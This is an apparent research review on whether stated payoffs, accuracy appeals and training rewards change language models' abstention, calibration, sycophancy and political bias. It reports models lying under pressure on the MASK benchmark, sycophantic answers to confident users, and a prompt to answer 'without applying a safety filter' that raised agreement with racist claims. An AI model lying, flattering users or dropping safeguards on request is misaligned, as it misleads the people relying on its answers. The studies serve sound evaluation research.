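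The individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it should not answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the "I abstain" line, such reversals affected an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and 40% in one version of OLMo 3. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs, which would make some reversals legitimate, and that random variation could produce others.

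With the line in place, reversals were rare, and the flat abstention rate has a more charitable explanation. A model that thinks nearly all its answers have less than a 50% chance of being right should decline nearly every question at every threshold. The final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5 and got only 32% of them right when forced to answer. But the checkpoints' judgements of their own answers held more information than their abstentions showed. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its answer was true, used known correct answers to convert the response into a probability, and applied the threshold to that probability outside the model. At t = 0.5, this procedure answered 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were correct.

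Abstention also had little room to rise from 93%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B abstained on only 63% of questions at t = 0.5, and its abstention rate rose by just 3.4 points at t = 0.9.

Moon then supplied the probability, so the model didn't have to estimate how likely it was to be right. Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. In that example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). They scored 0.18 when the prompt posed the problem in the abstract, without a real question.

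Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, came closer to applying the rule when Moon supplied the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 respectively. But they barely changed how often they abstained on real questions. A model may therefore be able to work out what a payoff implies without using that reasoning when it answers.

### Does a reward for abstaining work better than a penalty?

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a single prompt that asked for a confidence estimate, announced payoffs, and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main comparison, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so a model maximising its expected score would answer only when more than 70% sure.

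GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions about obscure facts under a plain prompt, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the combined prompt it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. So it withheld many wrong answers, but a well-calibrated model that followed the payoffs would have been wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions it answered.

Telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, without describing any payoffs, had a larger effect on how often they answered. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%. Meta's Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%, which resembles the behaviour of Moon's small checkpoints.

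Zong and colleagues tried different payoffs and found that the reward for abstaining was the part of the prompt that most affected selective answering. According to Moon, the error penalty mattered far less. This may look like a quirk of language models, but a perfect score-maximiser would show some of the same pattern. If the penalty is b and the reward for abstaining is g, the threshold is

t = (b + g)/(1 + b).

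With a penalty of b = 1 for errors and a reward of g = 0.4 for abstaining, the confidence a model needs to justify answering is 0.70. Adding 0.2 to the reward raises this threshold to 0.80, while adding 0.2 to the penalty raises it only to about 0.73. The reward for abstaining ought to matter more than the penalty for errors, so the finding is only weak evidence that models misunderstand the payoffs.

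It seems to conflict with Moon's result, because t in Kalai and colleagues' wording is a reward for abstaining, and changing it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond to whether a prompt rewards abstention, and much less to the size of the reward. If so, the reward works mainly as another way of telling the model that abstention is acceptable.

An experiment with unanswerable exam questions also suggests that models respond to the prompt's wording. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models pick a remaining option or abstain. They focused on questions that each model had reliably solved when the correct option was there. When the prompt warned that all the options might be wrong, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on about 13% of these questions, whether the stated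 penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. When the prompt stated the penalty without the warning, it did so on 23.5%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the warning cut wrong choices from 31% to 9%.

However, the penalties varied too little to test much. A correct answer was worth 4 points, so even with a 2-point penalty, any option with more than a one-in-three chance of being right was worth choosing. A model that mistakenly thought a remaining option was probably correct should have chosen it at all three penalties.

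### Why the results disagree

Model size is one plausible reason for the difference. Kalai and colleagues tested the leading model from each of four companies. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller and cheaper models, such as GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5, and Moon's were smaller still. Moon also gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions of the type Kalai and colleagues had used. The leading models had abstained more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, but none of the small models did so detectably. The prompts at these two thresholds differ only in the number, so the leading models' increase between them cannot come from a newly offered option. That increase is the best evidence that a stated penalty can affect a model's decisions.

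The effect was still far from what the rule required. Moon reports that the leading models' scores under the 9-point penalty ranged from −1.01 points per question for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that loses 9 points per error must answer at least 11% of all questions wrongly to average −1.01, and at least 17% to average −1.50.

Model size does not fully explain whether models respond to the reward, since Moon's two models with 32 billion parameters were no more responsive than the small ones when deciding whether to answer. Moon also summarises other researchers' work that found partial responses in large models. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) observed more abstention at higher confidence thresholds, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when it needed to be only 10% sure.

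Extended reasoning does not seem to be enough either. Wang and colleagues tested reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which write out intermediate steps before answering. At high penalties, the DeepSeek version's decisions matched its own confidence on only 12% of HLE questions, the worst result of the ten models.

The studies also worded their prompts differently. Kalai and colleagues' prompt tells the model to abstain below a certain probability, so a model can comply without working anything out from the payoffs. RiskEval states the penalty for an error. Moon compared several wordings at the same 0.75 threshold in the small checkpoints, and abstention was 10% with one paraphrase of the rule and 35% with another. It was 55% with a line that permitted "I don't know" and gave no threshold. Since two paraphrases of one rule differed by 25 points, a result from a single wording, whether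 null or positive, is weak evidence about whether a model can respond to payoffs.

Models have improved considerably since these experiments. The most relevant evidence on late-2026 models concerns a related question, whether they reject engineering problems that have no solution. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on steel beams under loads that would collapse them and turbine disks spinning faster than their bursting speed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs without rejecting any of the 70 possible ones, and GPT-6-Astra missed only one.

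Slightly older models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beam problems when it had to supply a full set of answers, although it could calculate the collapse load precisely. It rejected all 20 of a new set of impossible problems when asked only whether the load was feasible. Rewording the instruction about when to decline helped on the original problems but not consistently on new ones.

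Yang and Wang also added a confidence target to the prompt. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had accepted 9 and 13 of 18 impossible disks without the target, but accepted none with it. This is a promising sign that newer models respond to stated standards. But because they tested only one target, the result cannot show whether the specific number mattered or whether any mention of confidence would have made the models more careful.

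The studies support a fairly strong conclusion that offering or encouraging abstention changes behaviour in models of every size, sometimes drastically. They support a weaker conclusion that changing the payoff has a visible but insufficient effect in the leading models of late 2025 and little or none in most smaller ones. The best current models may well do considerably better, since they follow complicated instructions more reliably, but a researcher who wants to use a stated payoff should test the particular model and prompt.

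### What counts as a passed manipulation check

In people, a manipulation check can be as simple as measuring how long they take to answer, as in Graham's study of economic forecasts. The nearest equivalent in a model is measuring the length of its reasoning. Longer reasoning would show that mentioning a tip had some effect on the model's processing, but the model might use the extra words to discuss the tip instead of the question, as the Gemini models did with the shutdown email.

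A rise in abstention is not enough either, because one line offering "I abstain" can produce it. And a fall in bias cannot serve as the check, since that is the result the experiment is supposed to explain. The check should change the price and nothing else:

1. Choose neutral questions of mixed difficulty, with no party label, persona or user opinion in the prompt.
2. State a threshold of 0.5 in one version and 0.9 in the other, and offer abstention in identical words in both.
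3. Confirm that the model declines more questions at 0.9, by more than it would if the same prompt were simply repeated.
4. Look for questions that it declined at 0.5 and answered at 0.9. There should be very few.
5. Make the model guess on the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did. Its guesses should be less accurate than the answers it chose to give.

Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 55 at 0.9. When forced to guess, it gets 17 of the 25 it declined only at 0.9 right (68%), and it is right on 43 of the 45 it still answers. This model passes, because the higher threshold made it withhold answers that were probably correct but not certain enough. A model that declines 5 questions without any rule, and 90 at both thresholds, fails because raising the threshold did not change how many it declined. If a model declines nearly everything at both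 thresholds, the researcher should first try easier questions or lower thresholds, since it may have had too few answers left to withhold.

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold and which questions it answers, because a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Reports should also state how abstentions were counted, because many replies hedge without openly declining. For one reasoning model, the abstention rate was 20% under one grading method and 1% under another.

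A model can pass without following the stated payoff perfectly. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested were badly overconfident, but they did respond to the threshold, and that response may be enough to show that a stated payoff has some influence. Their overconfidence does mean that the effective incentive was weaker than the prompt implied. If a model treats a 9-point penalty like a 2-point one, it has less reason to abandon a slanted answer, so a bias that survives is weaker evidence of a belief. A surviving bias would be no evidence of a belief in Moon's small checkpoints, which hardly distinguished a threshold of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

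Appeals and tips are harder to check because they contain no threshold to vary. A clear gain in accuracy on neutral questions would show that an appeal had worked, but no gain could mean either that the model ignored the appeal or that it was already answering as well as it could.

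## Does asking a model for accuracy reduce its political or user-pleasing bias?

A model may respond to a stated payoff on neutral questions and still give slanted answers on political ones. Few researchers have tested whether payoffs reduce the slant. Most have tried plain instructions, such as requests to be accurate, neutral or honest. These instructions often change what a model reports, but they don't always bring the report closer to any belief the model holds.

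### Human experiments repeated on ten models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reran four experiments from 2013 to 2016 in which political scientists studied how 8,558 people form opinions about policies. In each experiment, participants received information about a policy and said how much they supported it. Some also read something that pushed them towards a side or was meant to make them more even-handed.

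| Policy | Push towards a side | Encouragement to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Party endorsements, and notice that participants would have to justify their party loyalty | Notice that they would have to justify their opinion |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicized claims casting doubt on the science | Warnings, corrections and an accuracy prompt |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | A description of the parties as polarized | No such description |
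| Tax cuts and an education bill | Polarized parties, and notice that the policy would affect the participant | Neither of these |

People who expected to justify their party loyalty sided with their party more on the energy law, but those who expected to justify their opinion answered much like the control group. In the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, politicized claims lowered support, and the warnings, corrections and accuracy prompts all raised it again.

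The ten models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They were given no persona, read the same text as the human participants, and replied with numerical ratings. A full set was 3,574 responses per model across 73 conditions. Pate and colleagues then ranked the conditions from least to most support for each model and measured how well that ranking matched the human one, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

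Refusals left only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons between a model and a human experiment. Three of the 22 showed a statistically significant positive match, and the highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. In the experiment on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, the models reproduced the direction of people's opinion changes (up, down or no clear change) in 17% to 54% of conditions. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

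These models did not imitate human motivated reasoning, but an accuracy prompt could still reduce their bias. Suppose a party endorsement raises a model's support for the energy law from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, but only from 4 to 4.4 when we add an accuracy prompt. The accuracy prompt has removed 60% of the endorsement's effect, however poorly the model's other ratings match those of people. The energy experiment combined endorsements with accuracy prompts in a way that would allow this calculation, but Pate and colleagues mainly compared whole patterns of ratings with the human ones.

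The original experiments also limit what a rerun could show. The accuracy prompt had no effect on people's opinions of the energy law, so a model that ignored it would have behaved like the human participants. In the fracking and nanotube experiment, the accuracy prompt accompanied a correction, so its own effect can't be isolated. The models also supported both technologies in almost every condition, which left little bias for a prompt to remove. The other two experiments had no accuracy prompt and only left out the push towards a side.

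The models rated policies and, in two of the experiments, also the strength of the arguments for and against them. Neither kind of rating can be checked against a known fact, so even if a model weighs the arguments more fairly, we can't tell whether its answer is closer to the truth. It's also unclear how a party endorsement should affect a model that belongs to no party. Pate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with political personas showed humanlike motivated reasoning. But when they gave some of their own models the demographic profiles of the participants in the fracking and nanotube experiment, the match with people remained weak.

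Refusals were also a problem because they depended on the prompt. On the energy law, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined to answer when the prompt gave no motivation, while Claude 3 Haiku declined only when the prompt mentioned justifying a party loyalty. An accuracy prompt can therefore change a model's average answer by changing how often it answers. Asking for reasoning before the rating removed most of the refusals but did not make the models' answers more humanlike. Most of the ten models were small or old by early 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

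### Who does the model think is asking?

A model may still tailor its answers to an audience when the prompt has no persona. In Törnberg and Schimmel's survey experiment, the models' usual Democratic lean reversed when the asker was a conservative Republican. The asker offered no argument or evidence, so the models' beliefs about the policies probably didn't change, and at least one of each model's two sets of answers was probably tailored to the audience.

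Törnberg and Schimmel give reasons to doubt that the answers models give without a label are their real views. They suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning asker when the prompt names nobody. Labeling the asker progressive changed the answers much less than labeling the asker conservative did, raising the share closer to Democrats by only 10 to 17 percentage points. The conservative label had about eight times the effect of the progressive one, measured by how closely the models' answers matched each party's.

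To test this, they asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher auditing AI made almost no difference to their answers. When the asker was not identified, the models guessed 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer, compared with 87% for an asker identified as progressive and 19% for one identified as conservative.

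These replies don't prove that the models chose their answers to please the asker, because a model that favours an answer for some other reason may assume that the asker favours it too. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left when the asker had no label shifted most to the right when the asker was labelled conservative, which they take as a sign of accommodation. But there were only six models, and the same pattern would appear if the conservative label brought them all to a similar position, because those starting further left would have further to move.

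Asking for accuracy has the same weakness as a baseline prompt because it also gives the model a clue about who is asking. If "please answer as accurately as possible" reduces a model's bias, the model may have stopped tailoring its answers to its audience, or it may have inferred a different audience and tailored its answers to that one. Opinion questions have no correct answer that would help tell these explanations apart.

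### When a model moves to the centre

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that reminding a model that it is taking a political test can slightly reduce its measured lean. They gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the test-taker agrees or disagrees with 62 statements and gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. For each model and persona, they sampled 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. Most runs moved slightly closer to the centre with the reminder, but for some combinations of model and persona, adding the test's official disclaimer made hardly any difference or had the opposite effect.

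Debevc and colleagues attribute the shift to the framing of the task and do not take it as evidence that the models became more neutral. A model can score near the centre by giving moderate answers or by giving answers that have little to do with the statements. Random answers put a model exactly at the centre once the biases from answer order and format are averaged out. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, and only half of its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction typical of larger models, as expected by chance.

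A model can also approach the centre by giving milder answers on the same side. The largest Gemma model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61% of the economic statements with no persona, and on 21% when told to be a centrist. But 64% of its answers still pointed left, compared with 71% before. A researcher who saw only the average score might conclude that the centrist prompt had removed much of the bias, although the model still took the same side on most questions. The same problem arises when people's reported probabilities drift towards 50% under a complicated payment rule.

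Debevc and colleagues tried instructing models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models discussed a statement before choosing an answer, this instruction raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on average, on a scale with three steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It also raised agreement with statements about astrology and the advantages of a one-party state by 1.2 steps each. It's much more likely that the instruction made the models agreeable than that it uncovered a hidden belief in all three statements.

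More reasoning did not move the models to the political centre either. The Qwen models gave more consistent results when they reasoned before answering, but their economic scores moved a third of a point further left. The two modes also used different sampling settings, so the reasoning may not have caused the whole shift. An accuracy incentive that works by making a model think longer could leave its political lean unchanged or increase it.

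### Telling a model not to please the user

Training can reduce sycophancy by changing a model's weights, but a prompt leaves them unchanged. If an instruction reliably makes a model give a correct answer that it had not given to a mistaken user, the model must already have been able to produce that answer. Prompts are therefore a promising way to distinguish a sycophantic answer from a belief, at least on questions with correct answers.

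Telling a model not to be sycophantic does not reliably make it less so. *SWAY* (2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions to which users attached a hint such as "It is probably not the case". Adding "Do not be sycophantic" and an instruction to ignore the user's premise left sycophancy largely unchanged in many models and increased it in some. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus improved most, but the hint still influenced them somewhat.

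In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of instruction with changing the user's message. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten statements that asserted or denied the claim with varying certainty, including "I believe that…" and "I am convinced that…". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each replied to all 440 prompts, and two models scored every reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

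Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. It was higher for claims beginning "I believe" than for claims beginning "The user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then tried three remedies on the assertions. Their estimates imply the following reductions in the odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy:

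- 46% when the prompt told the model to respond "without being sycophantic".
- 62% when the model rewrote the claim as a question before answering it.
- 81% when a separate model rewrote the claim and passed on only the question.

A neutral question therefore worked better than a direct order. However, the separate rewriting step removes the directional cue instead of giving the model a reason to resist it. With human respondents, this would be like deleting the president's name from a question about unemployment rather than paying people to answer correctly with the name still there. The scoring also exaggerates the contrast, because a reply to a plain question has no stated opinion to agree with. When the answering model does the rewriting itself, the user's claim is still in its context, so the 62% reduction is better evidence that a model can disregard a cue.

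These results don't show whether the models' answers became more accurate, because Dubois and colleagues chose questions without a single correct answer. They say the effect on factual accuracy still needs testing. Most replies also scored very low for sycophancy to begin with (the median was 1 out of 15), so the large relative reductions apply to fairly mild sycophancy.

Longer instructions have worked on more recent models. *FIGS* (2026) describes a detailed system prompt that tells the model to hold its position under pressure, draw proportionate conclusions, and stay warm. In multi-turn conversations, the prompt reduced the sycophancy rate from 27% to 8% in GPT-6-Astra and from 64% to 25% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers tuned it by hand against their own scoring guide, so it probably does better on this test than it would elsewhere.

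A more neutral "factual" prompt lowered sycophancy by another 5 to 18 percentage points across the four models tested. But it also made the models fail more often to acknowledge users' feelings appropriately, with failure rates between 8% and 42%. Some of the extra reduction may therefore reflect a colder manner overall rather than greater truthfulness.

Both prompts include instructions for how to respond when a user pushes back. A model that follows an instruction to stand firm will defend a wrong answer as readily as a right one, whereas an accuracy incentive should make it stand firm only when it is probably right. A test using questions with correct answers could distinguish these effects by including both users who are right and users who are wrong.

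### Comparing answers under pressure with neutral answers

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses claims with known answers to separate honesty (whether a model says what it believes) from accuracy (whether what it believes is true). A typical claim concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as writing on behalf of someone who would benefit from the error, and other prompts ask about it neutrally.

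Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard describes how the benchmark decides what a model believes:

1. Ask the model directly about the claim three times, without pressure.
2. If the three answers differ, record that the model has no stable belief.
3. If they agree, ask two related questions whose answers should fit the same belief.
4. If all the answers fit together, treat them as the model's belief and compare it with the statement made under pressure.

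A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. The designers removed prompts containing information that could legitimately change that belief, so in principle only the incentive to misreport differs between the two settings. This addresses a weakness of many sycophancy tests, in which a user's confident opinion could count as evidence.

The leaderboard's honesty score is the percentage of cases in which the model does not lie. Evasive replies and cases without a stable belief raise the score, and together they make up about 25% to 35% of responses. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 60. If 30% of its responses were evasive or lacked a stable belief, it lied in 40% of cases and was honest in only 30%. A model could improve its score by becoming vaguer or less consistent.

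Scores for models from 2024 and 2025 varied widely, with Mistral Medium 3 at 43 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning at 95. Reasoning seemed to help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 72 to 82, but not OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 50, 49 and 47 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning can help a model notice that a requested statement is false, but it can also help the model carry out the request.

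Later scores are high but have not risen steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, lists honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions in system prompts to assert claims it knew to be false.

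MASK provides the clearest evidence that a model's report can differ from what it consistently says elsewhere. But some of its prompts explicitly ask for a falsehood, especially in the disinformation examples, where about half do. A model that complies is following instructions, much like one playing a persona. The model's answers to neutral prompts are also reports, and the consistency checks can only show that they are stable. If a model learned a partisan error in training and repeats it in every neutral setting, MASK will record the error as a belief and score the model as honest for repeating it under pressure. That score may well be right, but a model with a stable habit of giving the answer most users like would get the same one.

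*The MASK Benchmark* also tested something close to an accuracy appeal. According to a summary of the paper, a system prompt that told models to "always be honest" raised honesty by about 12%, but the models still lied in many cases. A simple request could therefore correct at least some of the false statements. The remaining lies are poor evidence of sincere belief, because the same models had contradicted them when asked neutrally. Bias that survives an appeal can evidently be insincere, just as a partisan may give an answer she doesn't believe because she enjoys cheering for her side more than she values a small payment for accuracy.

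### The combination nobody has tested

No study appears to have tested whether an accuracy incentive reduces the effect of a directional cue on a model's answers about checkable political facts. Seo and colleagues' trivia experiment used questions with correct answers and misleading users, but no incentive. MASK includes correct answers, pressure and an appeal for honesty, but the pressure comes from many sources besides politics, and the appeal includes no penalty for errors. Pate and colleagues combined party cues with accuracy prompts, but asked for opinions rather than facts.

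It is therefore unknown whether a promised score would reduce a model's partisan errors about, say, unemployment under a particular president. It is also unknown whether a larger penalty would reduce them more, and whether any reduction would come from more correct answers or from more random or milder ones. The leading models of late 2026 are the most likely to respond to a promised score, but the political experiments have mostly used older or smaller models.

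Simulated partisans would be a natural place to start, because their partisan gaps are large. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents, including party and ideology. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the human one. GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated the gap most, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistently partisan.

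*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gave models long life stories in the form of interviews. These personas reproduced partisans' exaggerated ideas of how the other party sees them more closely than simpler personas did. Surveys show how the other party's supporters actually answered, so researchers could mark these ideas right or wrong and promise the personas a reward for accuracy.

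A smaller gap under that promise would still be hard to interpret. The persona may have dropped an answer that the model represents as insincere, or the model may have stopped playing the persona to answer correctly. The model may also have imitated a result it learned from published experiments, in which partisans gave less partisan answers when paid.

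## What does rewarding correct answers in training reveal?

A training reward affects a model, whereas a score promised in a prompt may not, so the reward is the closest equivalent to paying a survey respondent. But Bullock and colleagues' payments taught partisans nothing new about unemployment, while a training reward changes the weights that store what the model knows. If a bias disappears after training, the model may have stopped misreporting a belief it already had, or it may have acquired a different one.

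### How a reward changes an answer

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose a user who dislikes Reagan asks whether unemployment fell during his presidency, and the model says "it rose" in six of eight attempts. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25. The two correct attempts score 0.75 above the average and the six wrong ones score 0.25 below it, so over many rounds "it fell" becomes the usual answer.

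If the model answers "it rose" in all eight attempts, every attempt gets the average score and the model learns nothing from the question. A person offered a payment can switch at once to an answer she has never given before, but a model in training has to produce the right answer occasionally before the reward can reinforce it, unless training on other questions changes its behaviour on this one. A biased answer can therefore survive training because the model gave it too consistently, even if the model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion.

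When training removes a bias, the model's accuracy on neutrally worded questions helps to show why. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions when asked neutrally, but on only 80% when a user suggests an answer. If training raises the second figure to 95% without changing the first, the model probably already knew the answers. If its neutral accuracy rises too, it has probably learned something about the subject.

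Testing the model on questions that training never rewarded also helps. An answer key about unemployment under Reagan contains nothing about the deficit under Clinton, so a model that loses its slant on the deficit cannot have copied the answer from the key. The amount of training also matters, because a few dozen rewarded questions cannot teach a model thousands of facts. But they can teach it a shortcut, such as contradicting whatever the user says, which would carry over to new questions and look like honesty in any test where users are always wrong.

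### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for correct answers alone encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, with each answer, and subtracted the quadratic penalty for misstating it. A correct answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earned −q². For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

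p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

As with the quadratic rule alone, honest confidence makes (q − p)² zero. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being correct and the other 40%. Its expected reward is 0.36 for giving the likelier answer with 60% confidence, 0.20 for giving that answer with 100% confidence, and 0.16 for giving the other answer with 40% confidence.

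The reward needs both the point for correctness and the confidence penalty. With the penalty alone, the model would lose 0.24 on average by giving its best answer, but nothing by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the quadratic penalty with the logarithmic one brings this problem back, even with the point for correctness. An absurd answer then earns a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

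Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answer would often be uncertain. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets that they had not used in this training. The confidence gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

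| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Confidence gap on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other datasets | Confidence gap on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The large gain in accuracy on HotpotQA barely carried over to the other datasets, so the model had mostly learned that particular task. The improvement in confidence carried over much better. Rewarding correctness alone made the model's confidence less accurate on the other datasets than before training.

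The model trained only on correctness had information about its own errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. Its stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time, no better than chance. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers ranked the right answer higher 72% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% elsewhere. With the combined reward, stated confidence did so 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% elsewhere. The combined reward seems to have brought out information that the model already had and, on unfamiliar questions, to have added some ability to judge its answers.

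Prompting narrowed the gap much less than training on the combined reward did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its gap on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained on the combined reward had a gap of 9 points even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combined reward and adds the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

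The model's stated confidence still does not reflect a coherent set of beliefs. On datasets outside training, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. The experiment also included no party labels or user opinions, so it does not show whether such a reward would reduce a slant.

### Training under a penalty for errors

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) compared penalties stated in prompts with penalties applied in training. When told they would lose between 1 and 100 points for an error, eleven frontier models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, much like the models in the other prompt experiments. The researchers then trained small models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for an error.

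On competition mathematics problems, a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers answered almost everything and got 11.4% wrong. A 1-point penalty reduced wrong answers to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by only about 1 percentage point, so the model must have had some way to recognise the problems it was likely to get wrong. Under a 10-point penalty, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. Losing those correct answers is still worthwhile under this penalty, because answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. Models trained on medical questions showed the same pattern on a medical test they had not seen.

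A trained model does not always learn the highest-scoring policy. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a 10-point penalty at one point declined 97% of the easy ones, but later declined only about 10%. A second model, trained with a 20-point penalty, stopped answering altogether and so scored zero. The first model would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the 20-point penalty, so the second model's refusal to answer was a training failure rather than a sensible response to the incentive.

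Each of these models had learned behavior suited to one particular penalty. To see whether one model could adjust, Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt each time. The resulting model declined more problems when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A person can react to a new payment without practice, whereas here changing the incentive effectively meant training a new model.

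Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had even less success. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with a stated confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 − t, a wrong answer earned −t, and abstaining earned 0. A comparison model saw the same changing thresholds but was always rewarded as if the threshold were 0.75. Across three training runs, tying the reward to the stated threshold produced no consistent improvement. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by only about 2 percentage points in both models.

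One difficulty is that training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers the reward for a correct answer from 0.35 to 0.15 and the reward for a wrong one from −0.65 to −0.85, a drop of 0.20 in both cases. If every attempt in a group is an answer, the average also drops by 0.20, so the higher threshold has no effect on what the model learns. It has an effect only if at least one attempt is "I don't know".

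The same model could judge answers better than its behaviour suggested. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy to assess whether each answer was right, and withheld answers that scored below the threshold. Compared with a simpler filter based on the original model's own judgement, this raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. So when a training reward fails to change a model's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information. The failure may come from the training method or, in this case, from the small number of questions used (504).

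### Reducing sycophancy without an answer key

Rewarding a model for matching an answer key gives it evidence about what is true, which makes it hard to tell whether training revealed a belief or replaced it. Mytsyk and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Bayesian truth serum, which needs no answer key. Because this reward cannot teach the model the right answer, it would leave a mistaken belief in place, which is an advantage for eliciting beliefs.

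SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, was trained on 800 true-or-false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times, and each time it also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". These 64 attempts took the place of the survey respondents. After training, adding the user's opinion changed 4% of answers on 100 new questions, down from 23%. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%.

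Neutral accuracy fell by 2 points, or two questions, so the model had not become better informed. Rewarding correct answers, with the answer key available, gave similar results, cutting the share of changed answers to 5% and leaving neutral accuracy unchanged. If the model had lacked the answers, training with the key should have raised neutral accuracy. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training can reveal an answer the model already had.

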